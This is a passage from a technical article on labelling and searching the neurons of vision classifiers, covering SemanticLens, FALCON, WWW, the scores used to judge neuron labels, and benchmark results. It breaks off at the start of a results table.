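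Averaging over more images reduces the effect of an object that happens to appear in one crop, such as a fence or a hand, but using too many includes images that hardly activate the neuron. Dreyer and colleagues found that the embeddings had stabilized by 30 images per neuron on ImageNet. For skin lesions, they had only 2,533 test images and used 20 per neuron. The twentieth image still produced, on average, more than 40% of the neuron's highest activation.

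Averaging keeps what the crops have in common, so it works well when they all show the same concept. If a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, its average vector falls somewhere between the two and may describe neither.

Most of the computation happens only once, when the foundation model embeds the crops. For the 2,048 neurons in the last stage of ResNet50v2, it must embed 61,440 crops, or 30 per neuron. Each search of the layer then requires only 2,048 vector comparisons.

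### Searching with words or pictures

A query can be a text, a picture or several of either. The foundation model embeds each one in the same space as the neurons, and the software averages the embeddings if there are several. A tester looking for neurons that respond to green things could enter "a photo of a green car" and "a photo of a green wall" together, or supply photographs of green objects.

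The software does not rank neurons by their plain cosine similarity $s$ to the query. It first subtracts their similarity to an empty prompt, which is the same phrase with the concept left out ("an image of a close up of"). The result is the alignment score:

$$a(k,q)=s(\vartheta_k,\vartheta_q)-s(\vartheta_k,\vartheta_{\varnothing})$$

Here $\vartheta_q$ is the embedding of the query and $\vartheta_{\varnothing}$ that of the empty prompt.

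Suppose a tester searches for "watermark" and the search compares two neurons. Neuron A responds to product photographs on plain backgrounds. Its similarity is 0.27 to "watermark" and 0.25 to the empty prompt. Neuron B responds to pale lettering laid over pictures, with similarities of 0.24 and 0.17. A ranks first on plain similarity, but it is nearly as similar to the empty prompt, so its 0.27 has little to do with watermarks. Subtracting each neuron's similarity to the empty prompt leaves A with a score of 0.02 and B with 0.07, so B ranks first.

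The formula also has a geometrical reading. If a hat marks a vector scaled to length 1, then

$$a(k,q)=\langle \hat\vartheta_q-\hat\vartheta_{\varnothing},\ \hat\vartheta_k\rangle$$

The difference in the first position points from "an image of" to "an image of a watermark", and the score measures how much the neuron's vector points in the same direction.

Dreyer and colleagues searched ResNet50v2 for several things a tester might worry about. The query "watermark" returned neurons that respond to watermarks and other text laid over images. The best matches for "person" included neuron 1216, which responds to people wearing a hijab, and neuron 1454, which responds to people with dark skin. The researchers do not consider such neurons faults, since a network may reasonably use separate neurons for groups of people who look different. They see a possible fairness problem when the network uses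 one of these neurons for an unrelated class, as it does with neuron 1454 for the class "steel drum". They could not have found this by search alone, because search doesn't measure how relevant a neuron is to a class.

Searches also found neurons for specific concepts, such as bioluminescence and bokeh, the soft blur behind the subject of a photograph. The queries "animal snout", "dog snout" and "cat snout" each returned neurons that fit that query.

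These are chosen examples, though, and the preprint reports a success rate for labels but not for searches. A search always ranks some neuron first, even when none fits, so a tester has to look at the crops before believing the result.

The query "Hamburg" returned a neuron that responds to ships and harbours, which Dreyer and colleagues present as evidence that the network can represent an entire city. A more cautious reading is that the neuron responds to harbours and Mobile-CLIP places harbours close to the word "Hamburg". CLIP-Dissect made a similar error when it labelled a stripe neuron "zebra". A high alignment score means that the foundation model associates the crops with the query, but the association may be loose.

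### Labels and the threshold for having one

Labelling uses the same score in the other direction, to find a concept for each neuron. The tester supplies a list of concepts, and the software computes each neuron's alignment score with every concept and labels the neuron with the highest-scoring one. If that score is too low, the neuron stays unlabelled.

For a single neuron, the empty-prompt term is the same for every concept, so subtracting it cannot change which concept scores highest. If Neuron B above had similarities of 0.24 to "watermark", 0.23 to "text texture" and 0.18 to "snow", subtracting 0.17 from each would leave them in the same order. Dreyer and colleagues say the subtraction makes labels more faithful, but by their own formula it could only do so by withholding weak labels.

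*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses a correction that can change which concept scores highest. It builds on an earlier finding that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two separate cones in the shared space. The software averages the embeddings of the 13,000 most frequent words in a large set of captions and subtracts this mean from every text embedding. It also subtracts the mean embedding of an image dataset from every image embedding, then rescales all the vectors. SemanticLens's empty prompt is a simpler reference point that takes almost no computation but depends on how CLIP happens to embed an incomplete phrase.

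The preprint uses a threshold of 0.025 for an inventory of the whole network and 0.01 for an analysis of the class "ox". Its main text describes the rule as any score above the baseline, which amounts to a threshold of zero. If "watermark" were neuron A's best match, A would therefore have no label in the inventory but would be labelled "watermark" in the ox analysis. The number of labelled neurons is partly a matter of convention, as it is with Network Dissection's cutoff of 0.04.

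The inventory used a long list of labels for colours, textures, animals, objects, parts, scenes, plants and foods. In the last layer of ResNet50v2, the most common label was "dog", which was given to 146 of the 2,048 neurons, followed by "insect" with 34, "food" with 32 and "bird" with 31. The high number of dog neurons is not surprising, since ImageNet has 118 dog classes. The list contains no breeds, so a neuron for terriers and a neuron for poodles would both be labelled "dog", and the count doesn't show how finely the layer distinguishes between dogs.

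The labels also vary by layer. Textures and colours are relatively more common in the early layers, while animals and objects dominate the late ones. ResNet50v2 has a larger share of neurons for whole animals than the original ResNet50, and a smaller share for parts of animals.

A layer can also be drawn as a map. UMAP converts each neuron's long list of numbers into a position on a plane, keeping close neighbours together. The software then groups neighbouring neurons and labels each group with the two concepts that best fit its average. On the map of the original ResNet50, one group lies apart from the rest, and its neurons respond to Chinese text. This agrees with what Bykov and colleagues found when they pasted Chinese characters onto ImageNet pictures, but here nobody had to suspect beforehand that the model responded to Chinese characters.

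### Comparing two networks

Neurons from different networks have no common numbering, and neuron 93 in one network has nothing to do with neuron 93 in another. Their embeddings can still be compared, because the same foundation model produced them. To measure how much of network $\mathcal{M}$ has a counterpart in network $\mathcal{N}$, the software finds the most similar neuron in $\mathcal{N}$ for each neuron in $\mathcal{M}$ and averages these best similarities:

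$$S_{\mathcal{M}\to\mathcal{N}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}_\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{\vartheta\in\mathcal{V}_\mathcal{M}}\ \max_{\vartheta'\in\mathcal{V}_\mathcal{N}} s(\vartheta,\vartheta')$$

$\mathcal{V}_\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{V}_\mathcal{N}$ are the two sets of neuron embeddings. If $\mathcal{M}$ had three neurons with best matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the result would be 0.7. Swapping the two networks can change the result. A network with neurons only for birds could score highly against one with neurons for birds and cars, but the reverse comparison would score lower because the car neurons have no good match.

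This comparison needs no text, so Dreyer and colleagues used DINOv2, an image-only foundation model. Among several ResNet50s trained in different ways, ResNet50v2 was the most similar to the rest and the original ResNet50 was generally the least similar. The original was trained for 90 passes through the data, compared with 300 to 600 for the others. With so few networks, it is hard to separate the effect of training length from the effects of other differences in training.

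ResNets of similar size were also more alike. ResNet101, for example, was more similar to ResNet50 than to ResNet34. This may be partly an effect of the measure, because ResNet50 has 2,048 neurons in its last layer and ResNet34 has 512. The best match among 2,048 candidates tends to be closer than the best among 512, even if both networks are equally related to ResNet101. But the number of neurons does not explain every result. The last layers of VGG-16 and ResNet34 both have 512 neurons, yet ResNet50's last layer was more similar to VGG-16's, even though VGG-16 has a different design.

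Looking at individual neurons is more informative than a single average. In the original ResNet50, neuron 93 responds to mop-like things, and the network uses it for both "mop" and "komondor", a dog whose white coat hangs in cords. ResNet50v2 has a neuron specific to the komondor. Neuron 485 in the original responds to a spotted texture that the network uses to recognise both burritos and German shorthaired pointers. A tester who saw only the label of such a neuron could easily misjudge its role in one of its two classes.

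Two neurons with similar embeddings may also do different jobs. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of zebra stripes and striped boarfish stripes. The foundation model places them close together, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may need a separate neuron for each. The score $S$ therefore measures whether two networks respond to similar-looking things, and it could be high even if the networks use those things differently.

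### What a failed search proves

For the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues labelled the relevant neurons with a special list of body parts, colours, textures, farm work, landscapes and breeds. Some neurons matched "water buffalo", some ploughing, and three horns. None matched the breeds Angus or Hereford. The researchers treat this as a gap in the network's knowledge and suggest that more training data on these breeds could improve its performance.

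The network may indeed lack these concepts, because ImageNet has a single class for oxen and training does not directly require the network to distinguish breeds. If so, the gap need not be a defect, since a network can recognise an Angus as an ox without identifying its breed.

Alternatively, the network may represent the breed with several neurons together. An Angus is usually black and has no horns, so a combination of neurons for coat, head and build could identify it even if none of them responds specifically to Angus cattle. This seems to be common. Dreyer and colleagues cite Net2Vec, an earlier method that learns a weight for every neuron based on how useful it is for detecting a concept, and which showed that most concepts require several neurons. A tester can check for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes all of a layer's activations as input. If the probe can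 separate photographs of Angus cattle from photographs of other cattle, the layer contains information that the search missed.

The foundation model may also be at fault. If Mobile-CLIP does not connect pictures of Angus cattle with the word "Angus", a neuron specific to the breed would get a low score. This is the easiest explanation to test, either by embedding photographs of known breeds and checking whether the right names score highest, or by searching with the photographs instead of the name. Dreyer and colleagues list the dependence on the foundation model as a limitation, and for skin lesions they switched to WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP model trained on such images. For specialised fields with no suitable model, they suggest that the network under test could supply the embeddings itself, though its space may be less well ordered by meaning.

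The labelling rule could also explain why "Angus" is missing, because it keeps only each neuron's best match and the ox list also contains "Black". If "Angus" came a close second to "Black" for some neuron, the breed would be left out of the inventory. A direct search for "Angus" would still find that neuron, so a tester should search for a concept by name before claiming it is missing, rather than rely on the list of labels.

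The other explanations for a failed search matter more when the tester hopes to find nothing. A tester who wants to confirm that a skin-cancer classifier has a neuron for ragged borders has reason to look further if the search fails, but one who wants to confirm that it has no neuron for rulers will be tempted to accept the result without checking those explanations.

### FALCON and WWW

Two earlier methods also embed a neuron's most activating images with CLIP and look for matching text. One of them, FALCON, uses a different technique, Grad-CAM, to find the region to crop. *CoSy* reports that FALCON then compares the crops with captions from LAION-400M, a huge collection of images and texts from the web, and extracts concepts from the five captions that fit best. To remove concepts that are incidental to the neuron, it also extracts concepts from contrasting images that hardly activate the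 neuron, and deletes those from the result. SemanticLens has no such step, and its empty prompt removes only what all prompts have in common.

FALCON is less useful for testing every part of a network because it explains only the neurons that meet its criteria for being interpretable. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) describes these as a small portion of neurons. In CoSy's experiments on a ResNet18, FALCON could be applied only to layers 2 to 4. SemanticLens gives every neuron a vector, but the vector means little if the neuron's crops have nothing in common.

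Dreyer and colleagues call the labelling procedure in WWW, from 2024, the most similar to theirs. WWW embeds a list of possible labels and the images that most activate a neuron, computes the similarity of each image to each label, and selects labels with a threshold that adapts to the neuron. It also measures how neurons contribute to a decision. The preprint cites WWW for subtracting an empty prompt, so that part of the alignment score is not new.

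Dreyer and colleagues name two differences. SemanticLens crops the images, and it averages their embeddings before comparing them with labels. The cropping probably matters more. If all the image embeddings have the same length, averaging them first ranks the labels in the same order as computing 30 separate similarities and averaging those, because the two results differ only by a factor that is the same for every label. Averaging does give each neuron a single vector, so searches and comparisons between networks take little compute.

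WWW is still used as a baseline. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) ran it on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, and its labels did worse on all three measures with a vocabulary of 3,000 common words than with about 1,200 concepts from Broden.

SemanticLens is new mostly in combining search, labels, comparison and relevance in one system. FALCON and WWW had already used CLIP to represent components by meaning for labelling, and ConceptEvo had already placed neurons from different networks in a common space, which it built from scratch. Fraunhofer HHI went further in its announcement of the journal article, calling SemanticLens the first method to represent individual components by meaning in a way that is scalable, works with both text and images, and needs no human intervention. "No human intervention" is too strong, since people write the list of concepts and inspect the neurons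 that match none of them. The institute's project page, *SemanticLens*, uses the more accurate phrase "minimal human input".

### The released software

The researchers have published their code as SemanticLens, a free Python library built on the machine-learning toolkit PyTorch. It divides the work into collecting the concept examples, embedding them, and analysing the vectors. It includes OpenCLIP, an open collection of CLIP models, and users can add other foundation models. In the introductory example, a few lines of code embed a chosen layer and search it for "cats" and "dogs".

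Unlike the experiments in the preprint, that example uses one of OpenAI's original CLIP models instead of Mobile-CLIP. It also collects images by activation alone, although the library can crop them based on attribution. Someone who copies the example will probably embed whole images, including the background, and should not expect the same labels as Dreyer and colleagues.

People who only want to try searching can use an online demo. According to the SemanticLens documentation, it offers a selection of vision models that the developers have already processed, so visitors don't need a graphics processor or have to install anything.

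## What makes a neuron's label correct

All of these methods return the best-scoring candidate label, which may still be wrong. To judge a label, a tester needs a definition of correctness and a way to measure how closely the label meets it.

A neuron's label is usually considered correct if it is faithful, meaning that someone who knows only the label could predict which images activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes a label as a human-understandable approximation of the function that turns an image into an activation. "Watermark" is therefore a poor label for a neuron that fails to activate on half of all watermarks, or one that activates on any printed text.

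A label can seem plausible without being faithful. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical chest X-ray classifier with a neuron labeled "lung opacity" that actually responds to one hospital's markings. If most of that hospital's patients had opaque lungs, a doctor looking at the neuron's top images would probably accept the label.

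Faithfulness also doesn't establish how the neuron affects the classifier's output, which is the subject of the argument's third premise. But *FADE* (2025), an evaluation framework for language models, uses "faithfulness" to mean the effect on the output. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that researchers measure this effect by amplifying or removing a feature and checking whether the text the model then generates matches the feature's description.

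### Comparing a neuron with a label, image by image

Researchers have evaluated labels with paid raters, annotated datasets and language models that predict activations. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 earlier studies fit a single framework, NeuronEval, which has three parts:

- The **activation vector** $a$ lists the neuron's activation on each of the $n$ images in the probing dataset.
- The **concept vector** $c$ lists, for each image, the probability that it shows the concept named in the label. This could be the share of raters who see the concept there.
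- The **score** is a formula that compares the two vectors.

Some scores need yes-or-no values. For these, let $A$ be the set of images that activate the neuron strongly, such as the top 5%, and $C$ the set of images that show the concept. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,|A\cap C|}{|A|+|C|}$$

Recall is the share of activating images that show the concept, and precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron. F1, their harmonic mean, is low if either is low. Under these definitions, the label is a prediction of the neuron's behaviour. Researchers who instead treat the neuron as a detector of the concept swap the two terms, as the same three researchers did in their later paper on statistical guarantees.

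Other scores use the full range of activations. With $\mu$ for the mean and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of a vector, the correlation is

$$\text{correlation}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

The mean activation difference (MAD) is the average activation on images with the concept minus the average on all other images:

$$\text{MAD}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}a_i-\frac{1}{n-|C|}\sum_{i\notin C}a_i$$

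Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the choice between scores with a neuron that activates only on pets. The probing dataset has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Four possible labels get these scores, with intersection over union (IoU) counted here in images instead of pixels:

| Label | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU |
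|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the three labels, only "pet" has a perfect IoU score. "Animal" has the same recall as "pet", because all three activating pictures show animals, and "dog" has the same precision as "pet", because every dog activates the neuron.

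The most common way of evaluating labels with people measures only recall. Raters look at the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether the label fits them. Their judgments fill in the concept vector only for those images, which is enough to compute recall but not precision. Raters who saw the two dogs and the cat, but not the bear, would agree that "animal" fits. Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect all used evaluations of this kind. SemanticLens has a similar limitation when it assigns labels, since its alignment score depends only on the crops that activate the neuron most.

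Precision alone can be just as misleading. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirmed a label if at least 80% of pictures of the concept activated the neuron. For the label "snowy_mountain", 95% of pictures of snowy mountains activated the neuron, but so did about 53% of pictures of other things. If one picture in a hundred showed a snowy mountain, about 5,300 out of 10,000 pictures would activate the neuron, and only 95 of those would show a snowy mountain, so recall would be about 0.02.

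Of the 32 neurons with confirmed labels in that study, 29 also passed a statistical significance test. But a significant result means only that a neuron's activations tend to be higher when the concept is present, which is a much weaker condition than faithfulness.

### Two tests for the scores themselves

A good score should fall when a label becomes too narrow and also when it becomes too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues check this by taking a neuron's correct concept vector and damaging it in two ways:

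- **Missing-labels test.** They change each 1 in the vector to 0 with a probability of one half. The result resembles a label that is too specific, such as "dog" for the pets neuron.
- **Extra-labels test.** They change random 0s to 1s until the concept is about twice as common. The result resembles a label that is too general, such as "animal".

They then count the neurons for which the score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score passes if this happens for over 90% of neurons in both tests. The researchers applied the tests to simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly and to about 5,500 real units in eight settings:

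- 1,400 output units of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, for 1,000 classes and 400 broader categories
- 2,048 neurons in the last stage of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet
- 365 output neurons of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs
- 512 neurons in the last stage of the same ResNet18
- two sets of 112 units trained to detect attributes of birds, such as wing colour
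- two sets of 500 output neurons, from the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL

An example shows why many scores fail. Of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, 50 are zebras. An ideal zebra neuron would have an activation of 1 on those 50 and 0 on the rest. If a concept vector misses 25 of the zebras, the average activation on the 25 it includes is still 1. The missed zebras count among the 49,975 pictures without the concept, where they raise the average activation from 0 to 0.0005. MAD, the difference between the two averages, therefore falls only from 1 to 0.9995, although the label misses half of what the neuron detects.

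The table gives several scores for this ideal neuron, first with half the zebras missing and then with 50 other pictures wrongly counted as zebras. The last two columns show the share of real units whose score fell in each test, averaged over the eight settings. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall across all cutoffs.

| Score | Zebra neuron, half missing | Zebra neuron, 50 extra | Real units, missing labels | Real units, extra labels |
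|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 46% | 100% |
| MAD | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 60% | 99% |
| AUC as in INVERT | 0.9997 | 0.75 | 53% | 100% |
| AUC, roles reversed | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95% | 59% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 96% | 99% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 99% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 100% |

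Only the last five of these scores pass, out of 18 that the researchers tested. Some of the five are closely related. F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, since F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), and correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean.

Recall fails because extra labels can never lower it. AUC and MAD fail because most concepts are rare. INVERT's AUC compares the neuron's activations on images with and without the concept, and when nearly all images lack the concept, a few mislabelled ones among them hardly change the result. The reversed AUC compares the concept values of activating and non-activating images, and extra labels hardly change it for the same reason. For simulated neurons, missing labels lowered MAD by 0.22 when the concept appeared in half the images, but by only 0.0003 when it appeared in one in a thousand.

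Real labelling errors are not random, so the researchers repeated the tests on the vision transformer with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet. Correlation still fell for over 99% of units in both tests, and recall still never fell when the label became too general.

The choice of images can also make a good scoring method unreliable. OpenAI researchers who labelled language-model neurons in 2023 computed correlations on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 top-activating inputs and 25 random ones, correlation fell for only 60% of units in the extra-labels test. In the zebra example, a random sample of 25 pictures would include any of the 50 wrongly labelled ones only about one time in forty. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still computes one of its scores on a similar mixture of ten top-activating passages and ten random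 ones.

### What passing the tests leaves open

Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient, since a score could change under both kinds of damage and still rank a wrong label above the correct one. They therefore also compared the scores on units whose correct concept is known from training, such as a classifier's output neurons. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one about 0. Correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU both 0.81, MAD 0.70, and recall 0.67.

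Recall scored well only when the list contained no overly general labels. On the vision transformer's 1,000 class neurons, it scored 0.999, but this fell to 0.08 when the researchers added the 400 broader categories.

Output neurons may not be typical, though, and nobody knows the correct label for a hidden neuron. In the two sanity tests, the researchers treated the concept with the highest IoU as correct for each hidden neuron, so those results depend on one of the scores being tested.

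The averages also obscure an exception on the output neurons of the Places365 network, where missing labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of neurons and AUPRC for 84%. Only correlation and cosine similarity fell for more than 90% of neurons in every setting.

The low F1 result is probably due to the cutoff for counting a neuron as active. Suppose a neuron counts as active on only five pictures, all from a class with 100. F1 is then 10/105, or 0.10. Deleting half the labels leaves about 50 and lowers F1 only about half the time. If two of the five pictures keep their labels, F1 falls to 4/55, or 0.07, but if three keep them, it rises to 6/55, or 0.11.

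Cosine similarity has a different weakness. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons, its result in the ranking comparison dropped from 0.90 to 0.04. The next layer of a network could cancel this shift by adjusting its constants, so the shift doesn't change what the neuron detects. Correlation's result stayed the same, so correlation is the safest choice of the five.

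### Errors in the concept vector

All of these scores assume that the concept vector is correct. Researchers who use an image generator often count the generated pictures as showing the concept and all pictures in an ordinary dataset as lacking it. But some of the ordinary pictures will show it too, so the concept vector has missing labels. These researchers then tend to choose scores that missing labels hardly affect, such as MAD and INVERT's AUC, and these scores favour neuron labels that are too specific.

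*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* checks a label by measuring the share of generated pictures that activate the neuron, which is a form of precision. By that measure, "dog" would get a perfect score as a label for the pets neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining precision from generated pictures with recall from human raters, or using another model to estimate whether each image contains the concept.

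Such a model makes mistakes. When the researchers replaced the dataset's annotations with estimates from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, correlation's result on the vision transformer's 1,400 output units fell from 0.94 to 0.70. A low score may mean that the neuron's label is wrong or that SigLIP failed to recognise the concept.

Human raters are also unreliable. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". With one such rater per picture, the zebra vector would include about 44 of the 50 zebras and about 6,500 pictures of other things. Three raters per picture would help, but would cost about $600 for a single neuron and label.

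The researchers mostly showed raters the images likely to affect the correlation, judging by the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate. To avoid bias, they gave less weight to the images they had made more likely to appear. This cut the number of images they needed by a factor of about 30.

They also combined the raters' answers with Bayes' rule instead of averaging them. If a concept appears in 1% of images and each rater errs 13% of the time, the concept is only 75% likely to be present after three "yes" votes, whereas averaging the votes would give 100%. This cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. Together, the two changes lowered the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

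Badly constructed test items can make a label look better than it is, even when the answer key is correct. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined tests in which a language model reads a feature's label and judges whether the marked words in a text fit it. In most texts that activated the feature, the strongest activation was on the middle word. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, so the exact figures are less certain than they look.

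Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can achieve without the label. Testers of vision models could similarly swap labels between neurons and check that the scores fall sharply.

### How many images are enough

As with INVERT's p-values, a long list of labels will contain some that fit a limited set of images by luck. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise evaluating a label on different images from those used to choose it. Yan and colleagues calculated how far luck can distort a score. Their theorem covers a finite list of labels and images drawn independently from some larger population. It gives a margin $r$ such that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the measured score of every label lies within $r$ of its true score in that population. For the AUC as INVERT uses it, the margin is

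$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{2\,\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

$m$ is the number of labels, $n$ the number of images and $\rho$ the share of images that show the concept. With 1,000 labels, 50,000 images, $\delta$ = 0.05 and concepts that each appear in one image in a thousand, the margin $r$ is 0.33. A useless label has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1, so this margin guarantees very little. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 2.1 million images. The number of labels matters much less, and increasing it to 20,000 would raise the margin only to 0.37.

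Accuracy, the share of images on which the label and the neuron agree, has a margin of only 0.01 under the same conditions, but it fails both sanity tests. A label that applied to no image would agree with the zebra neuron on 99.9% of images. A small margin means that the tester has measured a score precisely, even if the score is a poor guide to whether the label is correct.

These margins describe the worst case. When Yan and colleagues measured the actual errors for a ResNet50's output neurons, the AUC performed much better than in their simulations, probably because those neurons separate their classes well.

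The same researchers also proposed a way to measure how much a label depends on the particular images in the probing dataset. The software draws images from the dataset at random, with repetition, until it has a new set of the same size. It labels the neuron with each of 100 such sets. Instead of a single label, the tester gets a list of the most frequent labels, which together account for 95 of the 100 runs. For CLIP-Dissect, the 100 runs added only about 30% to the computing time, because the software can reuse the activations and embeddings.

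On average, CLIP-Dissect gave a neuron its most frequent label in 67% of runs for a ResNet50 and 51% for a vision transformer. Network Dissection did so in 79% and 91% of runs, but in only 28% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, compared with 54% for CLIP-Dissect. A stable label can still be wrong, since a method that labels a stripe neuron "zebra" may do so in every run.

Yan and colleagues also derive a minimum probability that the list contains the correct label. This guarantee holds only if the correct label is in the vocabulary and its true score exceeds every other label's by a known margin. A tester cannot confirm either condition from the runs alone, and a neuron with two equally good labels violates the second. The guarantee also covers only the population the images came from, so a hospital that changes its camera would need to retest the labels on new images.

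## How accurate automatic labels have proved

Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, so researchers test labels indirectly. Some generate images from the label and check whether they activate the neuron. Others identify which existing photographs show the concept and check how well its presence predicts the neuron's activations. Labels have scored much better on generated images than on photographs.

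### Drawing the label

*CoSy* (2024) introduced the method that later tests with generated pictures followed. It uses the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to make a set of pictures for each label, then compares the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. Its main score is the AUC, here the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control photograph does.

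The benchmark was first tested on 50 output neurons from each of four ImageNet classifiers. The correct label for an output neuron is the name of its class. The correct names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, while random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. Generated pictures of a class activated its neuron slightly more than photographs did, but the two sets of activations overlapped strongly.

INVERT, CLIP-Dissect and MILAN labelled 50 neurons in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. Average AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT, from 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and from 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN. INVERT may have had an advantage because it chooses labels by their AUC. MILAN was at a disadvantage because it often produced labels such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard to draw with an image generator. In a separate test on a ResNet18, every method scored lower in the early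 layers.

An AUC of 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds. It means that a typical generated picture activates the neuron more strongly than 95% of the control photographs do. If the control set is the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the other 5% are 2,500 photographs. Each ImageNet class has only 50 photographs in that set, so if the label is as narrow as one class, nearly all of those 2,500 must show something else.

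### The SemanticLens benchmark

Dreyer and colleagues adapted this test to compare SemanticLens with INVERT and CLIP-Dissect. They labelled the first 200 neurons in the last layer of five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet50v2, ResNet101v2, VGG13, VGG16 and VGG19. An older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, drew 40 pictures of every concept in the vocabulary. If $\bar a_i(k)$ is the average activation of neuron $i$ on the pictures of concept $k$, the score for giving that neuron the label $k$ is

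$$\phi(i,k)=\frac{\bar a_i(k)-\min_t \bar a_i(t)}{\max_t \bar a_i(t)-\min_t \bar a_i(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over all the concepts in the vocabulary. The concept that activates the neuron most gets 1 and the one that activates it least gets 0. If those two have averages of 4.2 and 0.2, a label with an average of 3.2 scores 0.75.

The researchers repeated the test with three vocabularies, each with its own images. These were the 1,000 ImageNet class names, 1,344 labels from Broden, and 531 labels from Paco, a dataset of object parts and attributes such as "mug handle". The results for ResNet50v2 were:

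| Method | ImageNet names | Broden | Paco |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVERT | 0.797 | 0.343 | 0.279 |
| SemanticLens | 0.754 | 0.448 | 0.488 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.713 | 0.490 | 0.448 |
| Random label | 0.055 | 0.086 | 0.129 |

All three methods did far better than chance, and none was best in every case. SemanticLens had the highest score for four of the five networks with Paco labels, but the lowest for the VGG networks with Broden or ImageNet labels. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.576 over all 15 combinations of network and vocabulary, SemanticLens 0.542 and INVERT 0.514. Dreyer and colleagues fairly describe the results of SemanticLens, their own method, as comparable to the others.

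INVERT must have chosen badly among the Broden labels for its score to fall from 0.797 to 0.343. Missing words alone can't explain the fall, because the formula gives 1 to the best concept in the vocabulary, however poor it is. One possible reason for the bad choices is that Broden's photographs contain few of the animals and objects that activate these neurons, which gives INVERT little evidence for choosing a label.

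Random labels did much better in early layers, scoring about 0.5 in the two earliest of the four ResNet50v2 layers tested. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to vocabularies poorly suited to those layers, which leave the highest and lowest average activations close together. But the formula divides by the gap between them, so a score of about 0.5 also requires the averages to be spread fairly evenly between the two extremes.

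Suppose the vocabulary has 100 words, and a late neuron has an average activation of 4 on pictures that match one word and 0 on pictures that match any of the other 99. A random label then scores 0.01 on average. An early neuron that detects a shade of green might have averages spread evenly from 2.0 to 2.4, because many pictures contain a little green. A random label for this neuron scores 0.5 on average, although no word describes the neuron well.

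A tester should compare each score with the random score for the same layer, because random scores can vary widely between layers. With ImageNet names, INVERT scored 0.648 in the earliest layer, where random labels scored 0.482, and 0.797 in the last, where random labels scored 0.055. Its advantage over chance was therefore 0.17 in the earliest layer and 0.74 in the last, although its own score differed by only 0.15.

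This test, like others that use only pictures of the label, cannot detect a label that is too narrow. For a neuron that responds equally to all dogs, "terrier" scores as high as "dog". *CoSy*'s AUC has the same limitation.

### The same labels on photographs

Zaigrajew and colleagues published results from both kinds of test in April 2026. They labelled 100 neurons in each of six networks with four methods, including their own, LINE. They computed the *CoSy* scores, then correlated each neuron's activations on ordinary photographs with SigLIP's estimate of how well each photograph fits the label. A bug in the published code of Describe-and-Dissect affected its results on the two vision transformers, so the table also gives averages for the four ResNets alone.

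| Method | AUC, six networks | Correlation, six networks | AUC, four ResNets | Correlation, four ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
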